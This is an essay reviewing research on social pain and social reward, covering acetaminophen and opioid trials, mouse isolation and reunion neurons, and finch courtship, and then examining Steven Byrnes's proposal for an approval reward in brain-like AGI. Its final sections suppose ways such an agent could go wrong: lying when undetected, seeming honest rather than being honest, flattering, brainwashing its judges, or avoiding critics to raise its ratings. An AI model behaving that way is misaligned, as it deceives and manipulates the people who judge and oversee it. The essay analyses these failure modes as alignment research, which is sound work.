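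Kozel then split the sample by how often people normally took acetaminophen. The drug changed the effect of exclusion in the 60 people who took it less than once a month (p = 0.039) but not in the others (p = 0.85). This doesn't show that the two groups differ, because a rough calculation from the published statistics gives a p-value of 0.10 or more for the difference between them. Oddly, excluded and included players also gave similar answers about how often they had received the ball. Either many people misread that question or something went wrong in the recording, so the study deserves less weight than its sample size suggests.

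Slavich's trial is closest to the original diary study, with the same daily dose for about the same time. Brooks, Cordero and colleagues (2025) report in *Social pain*, a systematic review, that only 15 of the trial's 42 participants took acetaminophen, while 14 took a placebo and 13 took no pill. Among people whose forgiveness scores were one standard deviation above average, hurt feelings fell by 18.5% on acetaminophen and hardly changed in the other two groups. Perhaps two or three of the 15 people on acetaminophen were that forgiving, so the 18.5% figure depends heavily on the statistical model.

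Hofman, Wieser and van der Veen (2021), in *Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses to social rejection*, measured a response that participants can't easily fake, the brief slowing of the heart when someone they expected to like them turns out not to. An hour after taking acetaminophen or a placebo, 72 students guessed whether each of 120 strangers had liked their photograph, then saw the supposed verdicts. Unexpected rejection slowed their hearts, but the slowing did not differ significantly between acetaminophen and placebo (p = 0.54). Neither did a brain wave that follows feedback.

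The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation. It could therefore have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as the gap on day 21 of the diary trial. However, Hofman and colleagues gave a single dose and did not ask participants how hurt they felt. An entry in Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch trial register, appears to describe the same study and names heart slowing as the primary outcome, so the study is best judged by its heart-slowing result.

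The drug did seem to affect the guesses. People on placebo became less optimistic over the session, while people on acetaminophen kept expecting approval at about the same rate (p = 0.002 for the difference). Hofman's team suggests that people normally learn to expect less approval because rejection hurts, and that the drug weakens this learning. But if heart slowing measures that hurt, people whose hearts slowed more should have lowered their expectations more, and they did not. The placebo group also started out more optimistic, a difference that narrowly missed significance, so its optimism had more room to decline.

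Brooks and colleagues conclude that all the acetaminophen studies they reviewed found that it reduces social pain. This overstates the evidence, because they count Hofman's study as a success based on the guesses, despite its main null result, and their review does not include Kozel's. The drug may slightly reduce everyday hurt over several weeks, but the effect keeps appearing in a different subgroup or measure, as chance findings would. None of these studies is a large, preregistered repeat of the diary trial, which is needed to answer the question.

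### Does acetaminophen dull feelings in general?

Acetaminophen might reduce hurt feelings by dulling emotions in general. Hofman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Durso and others (2015) in which people on the drug rated both pleasant and unpleasant pictures as less arousing. A mechanism specific to pain would not explain the weaker response to pleasant pictures.

Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, also found that 1,000 mg of acetaminophen reduced people's empathy for other people's pleasure. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, described in *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy*, the drug made blasts of loud noise less unpleasant and reduced concern for others who had to hear them. DeWall and his co-authors (2015) extended the argument to loss aversion and to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort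 of acting against one's own beliefs, reasoning that both involve the same brain regions as pain. But the more kinds of discomfort a painkiller reduces, the weaker its effect on rejection is as evidence of a specific link between rejection and pain.

In the diary trial, acetaminophen did not change how much positive emotion people reported. This does not rule out general dulling, which should make emotional reactions smaller but would not necessarily change the average. For example, Anna's mood might usually be 5 out of 10, rising to 7 on good days and falling to 3 on bad ones. A drug that halved her reactions would give her 6 on good days and 4 on bad ones. If she had as many good days as bad, her average would still be 5.

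A better test is to give people good and bad news under the drug and see whether both reactions shrink. Kozel's design was close to this test because it included some players and excluded others. Among the infrequent users, acetaminophen seemed to reduce the threat to excluded players' needs but also to make inclusion less satisfying. We would expect this pattern if the drug dulls feelings in general, but the result comes from the same shaky subgroup analysis.

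The finding that acetaminophen dulls emotion in general has not replicated cleanly either. Garrison, McDonald and colleagues found in *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing, Cognitive Control, and Negative Feedback* that a standard dose did not alter any of the brain responses they measured. If people rate their feelings less strongly while the brain responds normally, the drug would be changing something later than the first reaction, such as how people judge what they feel.

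### Blocking the body's own opioids

The body makes its own opioids, which act on the same receptors as morphine. Naltrexone blocks those receptors, so researchers can use it to test whether feeling close to other people depends on them. Such tests are relevant to social reward as well as social pain.

*Opioidergic tuning of social attachment*, a 2025 review, reports that naltrexone reduced how connected people felt when they read affectionate messages from loved ones, and that it was also associated with weaker feelings of connection in daily life. These findings are more relevant to social approval than most drug research is, because participants read what someone who mattered to them thought of them.

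A later experiment, *Naltrexone alters responses to social and physical warmth*, used a similar task in a scanner. Messages from close friends and family made participants feel far more connected than messages from strangers did. Naltrexone reduced this feeling of connection only slightly, and not significantly. The reported p-value is 0.08, but a two-sided test using the reported test statistic gives about 0.16.

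The brain scans provide slightly more support for a role for opioids in social connection. Among people on placebo, those who felt more connected had stronger responses to the messages in regions including the ventral striatum, with correlations of about 0.3. Among those on naltrexone, the correlations were slightly negative. Opioids may therefore help turn activity in these regions into a feeling of connection, although correlations in groups of about 40 people are imprecise.

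Studies of touch complicate this account. In *Touch Perception Altered by Chronic Pain and by Opioid Blockade*, healthy people given naloxone, another opioid blocker, found gentle touch about 10% more pleasant. If opioids simply made social contact rewarding, blocking them should have made touch less pleasant. Perhaps people with low opioid activity value comfort more, much as hungry people enjoy food more. But a theory that allows blockers to either increase or decrease the pleasure of contact needs to predict which they will do.

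### Opioid release during rejection

Researchers can also measure the brain's opioids directly, using positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a small amount of a radioactive tracer that binds to opioid receptors. When the brain releases its own opioids, they compete for the receptors, so less of the tracer binds.

Hsu and others used this method in 2013 with 18 healthy volunteers. *State-dependent μ-opioid modulation of social motivation* describes the task, in which participants learned whether they had been accepted or rejected by people they found very attractive and expected to like them back. This rejection is more personal than exclusion in Cyberball. *The opioid system in depression* reports that rejection reduced tracer binding in the ventral striatum, amygdala and thalamus, a pattern similar to that seen during physical pain.

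This is probably the best chemical evidence for an overlap. But people with more opioid activity in some of these regions felt less sad and less rejected, so the opioid release seems to be part of how the brain copes with rejection, not the cause of the hurt. As Woo's team suggested, a general response to stress could explain such shared chemistry.

According to *Endogenous opioid system dysregulation in depression*, a follow-up study found that people with depression released less opioid during rejection than healthy people did. This fits the idea that opioids help people cope, but the two groups differ in many other ways, and the comparison can't show whether the weaker release came before the depression.

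*Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood* describes a study in which 80 women received either 10 mg of morphine or a placebo before a stressful social task. Morphine prevented the usual rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, but did not reliably make the women feel better, which it should have done if opioids soothe social distress. The weaker cortisol response was associated with more negative mood after the stress and a stronger wish for pleasant touch.

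### What a shared drug effect can show

Unlike a brain scan, a randomised drug trial can show cause and effect, but it does not show where in the brain the drug worked. The same type of receptor can be found on many different neurons, so naltrexone could affect pain through one circuit and affection through another.

The result can also depend on what people believe about the pill. In *Effects of an open-label placebo intervention on reactions to social exclusion*, excluded people who knowingly took a placebo reported less hurt than those who took nothing (d = 0.77), although they felt their needs were just as threatened. The difference in hurt was about as large as the one on day 21 of the acetaminophen diary trial. A placebo group controls for these beliefs only if participants can't tell which pill they are taking. Placebos also relieve physical pain, but few people would take that as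 proof that rejection and injury share a pain mechanism, since expectations can affect many kinds of feeling.

Brooks and colleagues describe a trial in which 71 people with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, took duloxetine or pregabalin. Both drugs reduced physical pain but not the distress patients felt when other people dismissed their illness. The patients knew which drug they were taking and there was no placebo group, but the trial still shows why "painkillers reduce social pain" is too broad a claim, because different painkillers work in different ways.

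A much stronger test would measure the drug's effect on physical pain, rejection, an equally unpleasant experience without rejection, and a pleasant experience, all in the same people. If physical pain and rejection share a mechanism, the drug should dull them more than the other two experiences, and people who get more relief from physical pain should also get more relief from rejection. DeWall and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include physical pain, so their results can't show whether the drug relieved both kinds of pain in the same people, let alone through the same neurons.

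## Circuits for social reward in animals

A drug can reach neurons all over the brain, but in animals researchers can switch chosen neurons on or off. In optogenetics, they give particular cells a gene that makes them sensitive to light, then shine light on them through a thin optical fibre. If a mouse seeks more company when those cells are on and less when they are off, the cells help cause the behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the mouse finds company rewarding.

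### Measuring a mouse's liking for company

A common test of whether mice find company rewarding uses bedding. A mouse lives with its cagemates on one kind of bedding and alone on another, then explores a cage that has both kinds but no other mice. If it spends more time on the bedding where it had company, company was probably rewarding. *Striatal Circuits as a Common Node for Autism Pathophysiology* notes that researchers test drugs of abuse in a similar way. Curiosity about another mouse can't explain the choice, because no other mouse is there, but the mouse might be avoiding the bedding where it was alone.

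Lever pressing is closer to the behavioural definition of reward, because the animal must act to get company. The lever opens a door with a companion behind it, and the experimenter counts the presses. Raising the number of presses needed shows how hard the animal will work for company, and repeating the test with food allows a comparison.

Many experiments measure only how long an animal stays near a companion. This shows interest, but an animal may also approach because the companion is new or might be a threat.

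### Dopamine, oxytocin and serotonin

Gunaydin, Grosenick and colleagues (2014), in *Natural neural projection dynamics underlying social behavior*, recorded activity in the dopamine fibres of mice that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. They developed the method they used, fibre photometry, which makes chosen neurons glow more brightly when active. Activity in these fibres predicted features of how a mouse interacted with another mouse, but not how it explored a new object. Switching on dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area also made mice interact more.

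Mice will work to have these neurons stimulated even when no other mouse is present, so the neurons carry a reward signal. It is less clear that they reward company itself. In *Dopamine control of social novelty preference is constrained by an interpeduncular-tegmentum circuit*, stimulating them made mice spend longer investigating unfamiliar mice, but not familiar ones. Cross, Borland and colleagues (2024) report in *Distinct subcircuits within the mesolimbic dopamine system encode the salience and valence* that dopamine fibres to the core of the nucleus accumbens signal that a social event is important, whether good or bad, while fibres to its outer shell signal which it is.

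Animals can also spend time with companions without showing the usual dopamine response. *Altered Neural Activity in the Mesoaccumbens Pathway Underlies Impaired Social Reward Processing* describes rats with a defect in Shank3, a gene linked to autism. These rats interacted with other rats at least as much as normal rats did, but their dopamine neurons did not become more active during these interactions.

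Dölen, Darvishzadeh and colleagues (2013) used the bedding test in *Social reward requires coordinated activity of accumbens oxytocin and 5HT*. Blocking oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens stopped mice from coming to prefer the bedding where they had had company, but deleting the receptors from the cells of the nucleus accumbens itself made no difference. According to *Autism Spectrum Disorders and Drug Addiction*, the important receptors seem to be on serotonin-releasing fibres from the dorsal raphe, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. Deleting the receptors from the dorsal raphe abolished the preference, as did blocking one type of serotonin receptor in the nucleus accumbens.

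In this account, company causes the hypothalamus to release oxytocin in the nucleus accumbens, and the oxytocin causes nearby fibres to release serotonin. Stanford's *'Love hormone' may play wider role in social interaction than previously thought* describes the result as "a happy feeling", but a mouse's preference for bedding can't show that it feels happy. The experiments also don't show how the mouse's brain detects company.

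### Dopamine neurons that make mice sociable but uncomfortable

The dorsal raphe also contains dopamine neurons, and *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* tested whether they respond to being alone. After mice spent 24 hours in isolation, excitatory connections onto these neurons were stronger, while those onto dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area had not detectably changed. Moving a group of mice to a new cage together did not strengthen the connections onto the dorsal raphe neurons.

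When the researchers used light to switch on the raphe neurons, mice spent more time near a caged young mouse. When alone, however, they avoided the places where the light came on. They also wouldn't poke their noses into a hole to turn it on, which they would be expected to do if it were rewarding. Silencing the neurons made mice less sociable after a day alone but had no detectable effect on mice that had been living in a group. The researchers concluded that the neurons produce an unpleasant "loneliness-like" state that makes the mouse seek company.

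The recordings do not fit this interpretation neatly. A loneliness signal should be high while the mouse is alone and fall when a companion arrives, but the raphe neurons became more active when an isolated mouse first met another. The recording method detects quick changes better than steady levels, so it could have missed raised activity during isolation. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* also links these neurons to vigilance and arousal, which the sudden arrival of another mouse might well increase.

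A follow-up, *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state*, describes the effects of stimulating the neurons' connections to three areas. Stimulating one connection made mice more social, another made them explore more, and the third made them avoid the place where they were stimulated. The discomfort and the urge for company may therefore be separate effects that usually occur together.

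### Isolation neurons and reunion neurons

The best candidates for a loneliness signal are in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that also helps to control hunger, thirst and sleep. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sister mice that had shared a cage, kept them alone for up to five days, and then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been apart, the more they interacted. Isolation did not make them more anxious or more interested in objects. After five days apart, about an hour together brought their interest in each other back to normal.

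Liu and colleagues then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. One group of neurons, which they called isolation neurons, was active while a mouse was alone, went quiet when its companion arrived, and became active again when the companion left. Another group, the reunion neurons, was active only when the mice were together.

Stimulating the isolation neurons made group-housed mice seek more contact, and longer stimulation before a meeting produced more contact afterwards. Mice avoided the chamber where they received this stimulation, so it was probably unpleasant. Silencing the neurons in isolated mice reduced the rebound in contact. Stimulating the reunion neurons also reduced the rebound, and mice preferred the chamber where they received this stimulation. Most reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to isolation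 neurons, so company could switch off the loneliness signal through these connections.

The researchers also worked out how a mouse detects company. They separated sisters with a perforated divider that let the mice hear and smell each other but not touch. After three days, these mice sought as much contact as mice that had been alone. A drug that dulls touch made reunited mice take longer to lose interest in each other. Isolated mice that ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth then sought less contact with other mice, but a bare tunnel did not have this effect. The cloth quietened more than 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about a third of the reunion neurons, though the team recorded only 42 neurons in this test.

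### A set point for company

These results suggest a homeostatic system, which works like a thermostat. Its set point would be the amount of contact the animal normally has or needs, and the animal would correct any shortfall it detected by seeking contact. Liu and colleagues describe the system in words, but in its simplest form it could work like this:

shortfall = set point − recent contact

reward = shortfall before contact − shortfall after contact

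The same contact becomes less rewarding as a mouse's need for touch is met. Suppose the set point is 10 units of touch and the mouse has recently had 4, a shortfall of 6. A meeting that provides 5 units reduces the shortfall to 1, so its reward is 5. A second identical meeting can remove only the remaining 1, so its reward is 1.

| | Hunger | Need for company in mice |
|---|---|---|
| What the brain detects | Chemical signs of the body's energy supply | Mainly gentle touch |
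| Active during a shortfall | AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus | Isolation neurons |
| Active when the need is met | POMC neurons in the hypothalamus | Reunion neurons |
| Correction | Eating | Contact with other mice |

The needs for company and food also interact. Isolated mice lost weight, and stimulating the connection from isolation neurons to an appetite centre made mice eat less. This resembles the weaker midbrain response to food pictures that Tomova's team found in people after ten hours alone.

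The set point is the least certain part of the model, because a drive that builds up with time alone and fades with contact would produce the same rebound. Better evidence for a set point would be that animals used to more company suffer more from losing it. Recordings from the dorsal raphe offer some support. Isolation strengthened connections there more in mice that had lived with more cagemates, but this was a correlation across only 15 recordings. If reunion neurons end the search for company, silencing them should also prolong it, but it did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that they had reached too few of these neurons or that other mechanisms also signal when a mouse has had enough.

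The comparison with hunger also fails over long periods. In mice, the rebound stopped growing after five days of isolation. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that isolation of up to a week tends to make animals more sociable, but that harmful effects appear after two weeks or more and get worse with time. Starvation, by contrast, does not usually make an animal hostile to food.

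Food also replaces energy the body has used, whereas touch only signals that other mice are near. The cloth tunnel is therefore more like an artificial sweetener than a meal, because it reduces the craving without supplying the protection or help that other mice would provide.

### Is the liking for company innate?

The isolation neurons belong to a genetically distinct cell type, which suggests that at least part of the circuit is built in. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws on hypothalamic circuits like this one in his account of innate social rewards. Genes also affect the strength of the drive. Liu and colleagues tested six strains of mice, and some sought far more contact after isolation than others.

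Neither finding rules out learning, because a built-in circuit can respond to learned signals, and strains may differ in how readily they learn. All the mice in the isolation experiments were adults that had grown up with other mice. They might have learned to value touch as pups, when the feel of their mother's fur came with milk and warmth.

Harry Harlow's experiments with infant rhesus monkeys are the classic evidence against food as the explanation for attachment. He separated the infants from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, one made of soft cloth and the other of bare wire. The infants clung to the cloth mother even when only the wire one gave milk. If they had learned to love whatever fed them, they should have preferred the wire one. Warmth doesn't seem to explain the mice's liking for cloth either. Isolated mice ran through the cloth tunnel more often than the bare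 one, but they didn't stay in it. If they had wanted warmth or shelter, they might have stayed.

However, both results involve soft cloth rather than other animals. They suggest that gentle touch is innately rewarding, and an animal could then learn to like other animals because they provide it. Liu and colleagues also bred mice that lacked certain touch neurons, and these mice sought less contact after isolation. The circuit may have been missing its innate input, or the mice may have had less reason to learn to like company because they had never felt normal touch.

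Studies of development show that experience matters, but they don't show what animals learn from it. *Oxytocin neurons mediate the effect of social isolation via the VTA circuits* notes that isolating young rodents can make them more or less sociable as adults, depending on how long the isolation lasts. Neuroscience News' *Brain Circuitry Behind Social Behavior Revealed* describes two studies in which social experience changed how mice's brains responded to other mice. To tell whether pups find touch rewarding in itself or learn to because it comes with milk, warmth or safety, researchers would have to raise them with plenty of touch that never coincided with those things, which is close to impossible in a mammal.

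There is fairly good evidence that gentle touch is innately rewarding for at least some animals, though one of Liu's two main strains showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. The evidence that company is innately rewarding in any broader sense is weaker, and none of these experiments tested approval.

### Why company is not approval

A mouse's reunion neurons respond to touch, even from a cloth tunnel. The circuit described so far does not depend on what the companion thinks of the mouse, or even on whether the companion can think. If Anna's brain had only this kind of reward, a hug from Tom would please her equally whether he admired her talk or despised it, and a stranger's letter of praise would not please her at all. An engineer who copied the circuit would get an agent that seeks contact even with people who don't want it.

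The desire for company and the desire for approval should also be satisfied at different times. After a day in a crowded office, Anna may want no more company but still hope that Tom liked her talk. *Sexual dimorphism in striatal dopaminergic responses promotes monogamy in social songbirds* argues that birds that live in flocks but pair with one mate, such as finches, must have one reinforcement system that responds to almost any company and another that is highly selective.

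Stimulating the raphe dopamine neurons had a bigger effect on dominant mice. Social rank seems closer to approval, but a mouse becomes dominant largely by winning conflicts, and the others may give way because they expect to lose, without thinking well of the winner.

### A female finch's call during the song

The closest thing to approval in these animal studies is a female zebra finch's response to a courting male. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, measured dopamine in Area X, a part of the male's striatum specialised for singing, and also recorded from a neighbouring part of the striatum not connected to the song system.

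The experiments began with males singing alone. A speaker played a short burst of song-like sound over a particular syllable half the times a male sang it, so that he seemed to have made a mistake. Dopamine in Area X dipped after a distorted syllable and rose after a clean one. A prediction error signal should follow this pattern if the bird is comparing his song with a standard of his own. In young finches still learning to sing, dopamine also rose after versions closer to the song they would sing as adults, according to the University of Washington's *Fairhall Lab and Columbia University researchers join forces on groundbreaking study*.

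Then the researchers put a female in a cage next to the male's. While he sang to her, the difference between the responses to distorted and clean syllables fell by about half. In her presence, thirsty males also responded less to a light that meant water was available. If the female called during the song, dopamine in Area X rose by an average of 4.5 standard deviations. Calls made while the male was silent raised it by only 1.9, and in the neighbouring region calls had a small effect whether he was singing or not. This is a little like Anna judging her own delivery in rehearsal but watching Tom's face during the talk.

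These signals resemble approval in ways that touch does not, because the call comes from another animal at a distance and its effect depends on what the male is doing when he hears it. Knocks and bursts of song-like sound during courtship produced no reliable response, so a surprising noise is not enough. Recordings of female calls also produced no reliable response. Perhaps the male could tell that a recording was not a reply to him, but a recording also lacks the movements of a live bird, and the researchers did not time the recordings to match when a real female would call. In mice, too, *A Squeak Is Not Enough* found that a female's presence affected males' serotonin neurons in a way that recorded squeaks alone did not.

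It is less certain that the call means the female likes the song. Roeser and colleagues describe such calls as friendly signals that help birds to bond, but they did not test whether females called more for songs or males they preferred. An earlier paper, *Sexually dimorphic activation of dopaminergic areas depends on affiliation during courtship*, predicted that activity in a male's reward system would depend on whether the female's response was positive or negative. Roeser's experiment included no clearly negative response for comparison. *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches* gives some support to the idea that the calls show liking. It found that females called more as learning progressed around young males that copied their tutor's song accurately. The males may have learned from the calls how well they were singing, though the females could also have been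 responding to other differences between the birds.

A call may also excite the male because it makes mating more likely. The dopamine response would then reflect an expected sexual reward, and the female's opinion would matter only as a sign of that reward. The male could also have learned to value the call. Roeser and colleagues cite a study in which a mate's calls became rewarding to female finches in adulthood.

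The experiment also omitted two tests that the models of human learning from approval would require. It did not compare expected calls with unexpected ones, or check whether dopamine dipped when an expected call failed to come, so the response may not be a prediction error. The experiment did not test whether males became more likely to repeat the version of the song that had prompted a call, so the call has not met the behavioural definition of a reward.

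Even if it passed both tests, the male would not need any idea of what the female thinks. A fairly simple rule would explain the results: if a female is present and he is singing, release dopamine when she calls. That rule works for a finch because a few calls convey the message, but Tom can show approval in many ways, including some that Anna has never encountered.

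## Proposals to build an approval reward into an AGI

An engineer who wanted an artificial agent to care what people think of it would need a rule that covers far more signals than a finch's call. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute has spent years looking for such a rule for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns by the same kind of algorithms as the human brain.

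In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that someone has worked out those algorithms and asks him what to write in the reward function. The builders can choose any reward function, and he considers this choice the most important way to influence what the agent ends up wanting. If they choose badly, he expects the agent to lie and cheat whenever that benefits it. People also have innate rewards, and some people turn out kind and honest, so he looks to human rewards for ideas.

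Byrnes would start with two rewards, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. He thinks this reward alone could produce an agent that straps everyone to tables and drips heroin into them. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good about *you*. Byrnes thinks it leads people to follow norms, respect each other's wishes and take pride in doing so. He hopes Approval Reward would restrain the agent's sympathy.

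The project depends on Byrnes's disputed view that large language models probably won't lead to AGI. An AI researcher who admires his theory concedes in an Asterisk article that if they do, we can learn little about AI safety from it.

### The grounding problem

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and striatum and starts with almost no learned content. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the innate rewards, and genes wire it up in advance. Suppose a colleague tells Anna that Tom admires her. On this view, the thought "Tom admires me" is a pattern of activity in Anna's cortex, and she learned every concept in it during her lifetime. The pattern has to trigger an innate reward even though her genes can't specify which neurons will form it.

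Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes adds that it isn't enough to say the brain learns the connection. A learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when it was right, and some part of the brain has to compute that signal.

Fear of spiders illustrates part of his answer. A crude detector in the brainstem reacts to small things that skitter, and the person tenses up. A predictor in the learning subsystem then learns which cortical patterns accompany that reaction, such as those for the sight of a web or the word "spider". After enough repetition, the word alone can make the person tense. The innate reaction serves as the training signal, so the predictor needs no information about what the patterns mean.

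Admiration is harder to detect because it has no fixed appearance that a brainstem detector could pick out. The Asterisk article describes a 2012 model by Ullman and others that learns to detect something less obvious in stages. It starts with an innate detector for one thing moving another, uses this to learn what hands look like, and then infers where people are looking, since eyes tend to follow hands. Getting from "he is looking at the cup" to "he admires my talk" would take much more inference.

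### Approval Reward, step by step

Byrnes (2024) proposes a circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. If Tom turns to Anna, catches her eye and smiles about her talk, it would work like this:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and eye contact switch on a signal in Anna's hypothalamus or brainstem. Byrnes calls it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of the same species.
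2. A reflex draws her attention to Tom and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own bodily feelings.
3. Her cortex can still represent feelings, but now it settles on ones that fit what she is looking at. It represents pleasure because Tom looks pleased.
4. A predictor that learned to recognise Anna's own pleasure responds to this pattern. Because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats the pleasure as Tom's.
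5. A friend-or-enemy signal sets the sign of the reward. A friend's pleasure is rewarding, and an enemy's is unpleasant.
6. Anna's momentary arousal sets the size. Tom's reaction matters more if a lot seems to depend on him.

Byrnes draws diagrams instead of writing equations, but the last three steps amount to roughly this:

reward = friendliness (from −1 to +1) × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

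Liking Tom probably raises the first term and can also raise the second. Byrnes used to think people want approval in proportion to how much they like the person giving it. He now thinks arousal matters more, which would explain why people care so much about the approval of a boss they only mildly like.

None of these steps detects what Tom is pleased about. Byrnes argues that the circuit doesn't need to, because someone who makes eye contact or says "hey" is usually thinking about the person in front of them. Anna therefore learns to want Tom to be pleased with her. If the circuit fires more often when she watches people who are not thinking about her, she learns sympathy instead.

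The predictors can also switch on the flag when Anna merely thinks about Tom, so imagining his approval would be rewarding too.

This is an elegant idea, but the circuit would probably make mistakes. Suppose Tom is beaming at Anna because his daughter has just passed an exam. The circuit would reward Anna as if he were pleased with her, at least until she learned to tell whether his pleasure was about her. Experimenters could test this by having a participant's friend receive unrelated good news just before the two make eye contact.

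### What is known about the circuit

Nobody has identified the neurons for the flag, for the friend-or-enemy signal, or for reading another person's pleasure. Byrnes guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus. Liu and colleagues found their isolation neurons there in mice, but Byrnes treats loneliness as a separate drive. For arousal he names a specific candidate, the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem. To find the flag, he suggests locating the innate face detector and testing the cell groups it connects to one by one.

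He is confident about the predictors and the division into two subsystems, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". The preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. The Asterisk article cites a finding that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that genes specify a lot of detail there, but is not evidence for a circuit that responds to approval.

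Byrnes argues mostly from everyday observations that the drive is innate. For example, children want admiration very early, and he would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. But children could have learned to like approval, and Byrnes's preference for Hanks's admiration may come from a learned association between fame and good things.

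### Three ingredients for an artificial version

*Notes on technical alignment* lists what builders would have to supply. The agent first needs concepts of human emotions, labelled so that the reward function can find them. Byrnes considers giving the agent emotions of its own, as in the human circuit. He also considers writing the concepts by hand, but thinks this probably makes no sense. He leans towards letting the agent watch a lot of video, then having programmers search its learned model for the concepts and label them.

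The agent also has to use those concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Ordinary software can already detect faces and speech, and Byrnes would add a small reward for paying attention to people.

The third ingredient is the link from those thoughts to reward. Video is enough to train Sympathy Reward, but it can't train Approval Reward because the people in it are not thinking about the agent. Approval Reward requires live conversation, in which someone sets the agent a problem and is pleased with the answer.

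### Seeming honest and altering the judges

An agent rewarded by human approval would be rewarded as much for a lie that people don't detect as for the truth, and perhaps more if the truth is unwelcome. Byrnes expects the agent to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because it has to model how it comes across in order to predict people's reactions. Builders could try to stop this part of its learning while its motives were still good, but that would work only if the agent learned to be honest first.

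Byrnes prefers a less direct route, which he illustrates with Bob, who loves wine. Bob admires people who share his enthusiasm, wants to be someone they would admire, and ends up proud of being a connoisseur. Similarly, an agent that hated being confused might come to admire clear and honest thinkers and take pride in being one. Byrnes explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, though this is evidence from only one person. He also admits the scheme looks convoluted.

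A more powerful agent could change its judges instead of fooling them. Byrnes considers whether a superintelligence with this reward would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more. He answers that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can manipulate. If the agent's pride worked like this, it could want to *be* admirable without wanting to control its admirers. He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right setup. Research on approval offers little guidance, because participants almost never have power over the people judging them.

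Deciding when to stop training is also a problem. If the agent's reactions keep updating on people's responses, it will eventually reach situations where those responses no longer indicate what the builders intended. If the updates stop, the agent's understanding will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes mostly favours continuing, since people live with the same problem. He calls the resulting plan his favourite but expects it to fail.

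### What counts as approval

The reward function could respond to a signal such as a smile, to the pleasure behind it, or to a considered judgement of the agent's work. A signal is the easiest of these to detect and to fake. The human evidence suggests that a signal alone isn't enough, since Matyjek and colleagues argue that people find a smile rewarding only if they believe they helped cause it.

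Byrnes's circuit has a different weakness because it responds to pleasure. If the agent tells Anna that her draft is poor, she may be annoyed today and grateful in a month. Rewarding the agent for her immediate pleasure therefore favours flattery, while rewarding it for her eventual approval avoids that but, Byrnes thinks, would give it a reason to brainwash her in the meantime. People also want more than pleasure from those who judge them, since some people with low opinions of themselves choose a critic over an admirer.

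Builders would also have to choose whether to reward an AGI for being liked, admired or valued as a partner. Surveys link self-esteem to both being liked and being admired, but they don't show which is rewarding. For an agent meant to give unwelcome advice, respect for its accuracy seems a safer target than affection.

### Whose approval counts

The formula gives more weight to people who cause more arousal. Byrnes reports that his nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. Imaging studies have used judges whom participants rated highly or found attractive, but have not measured how much more one person's approval is worth than another's.

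Copying the human approval reward too closely could be a mistake. Exclusion upsets people even when a computer excludes them, and an agent that responded the same way might work for the approval of other programs. Byrnes thinks builders could use video recognition to choose whose approval counts. They would still need to prevent the agent from caring about teddy bears or ignoring some people.

The proposals would also need a rule for combining ratings from different people. Suppose the agent can please either 1,000 casual users, who each give it 2 out of 10, or ten experts, who each give it 9. If it adds up the ratings, it should please the casual users, because their total is 2,000 and the experts' is only 90. If it averages them, it should please the experts, but it can then also raise its score by avoiding anyone likely to criticise it. Leary's theory doesn't specify how to combine ratings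 either.

### Approval or approval minus expectation

The builders also have to decide what to compare approval with. In the fitted models of self-esteem, people feel better about themselves when they get more approval than they expected, so an engineer might want to use that difference as the reward.

Suppose Tom rates an agent's work 8 out of 10 every time. The agent expects a 5 at first and has a learning rate of 0.2.

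| Job | Expected rating | Reward = approval | Reward = approval − expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 8 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5.60 | 8 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 6.08 | 8 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 7.60 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Total after 100 | | 800 | 15 |

Under the second reward, the agent soon gets almost nothing for pleasing Tom. Each update changes the expectation by the learning rate times the error, so the errors add up to:

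total reward = (final expectation − first expectation) / learning rate

Here the total is (8 − 5) / 0.2, or 15, however long the agent works for Tom. If he always gave it a 3, the total would be −10. Over 100 jobs, the gap between being liked and disliked is therefore 500 points under the first reward, but only 25 under the second.

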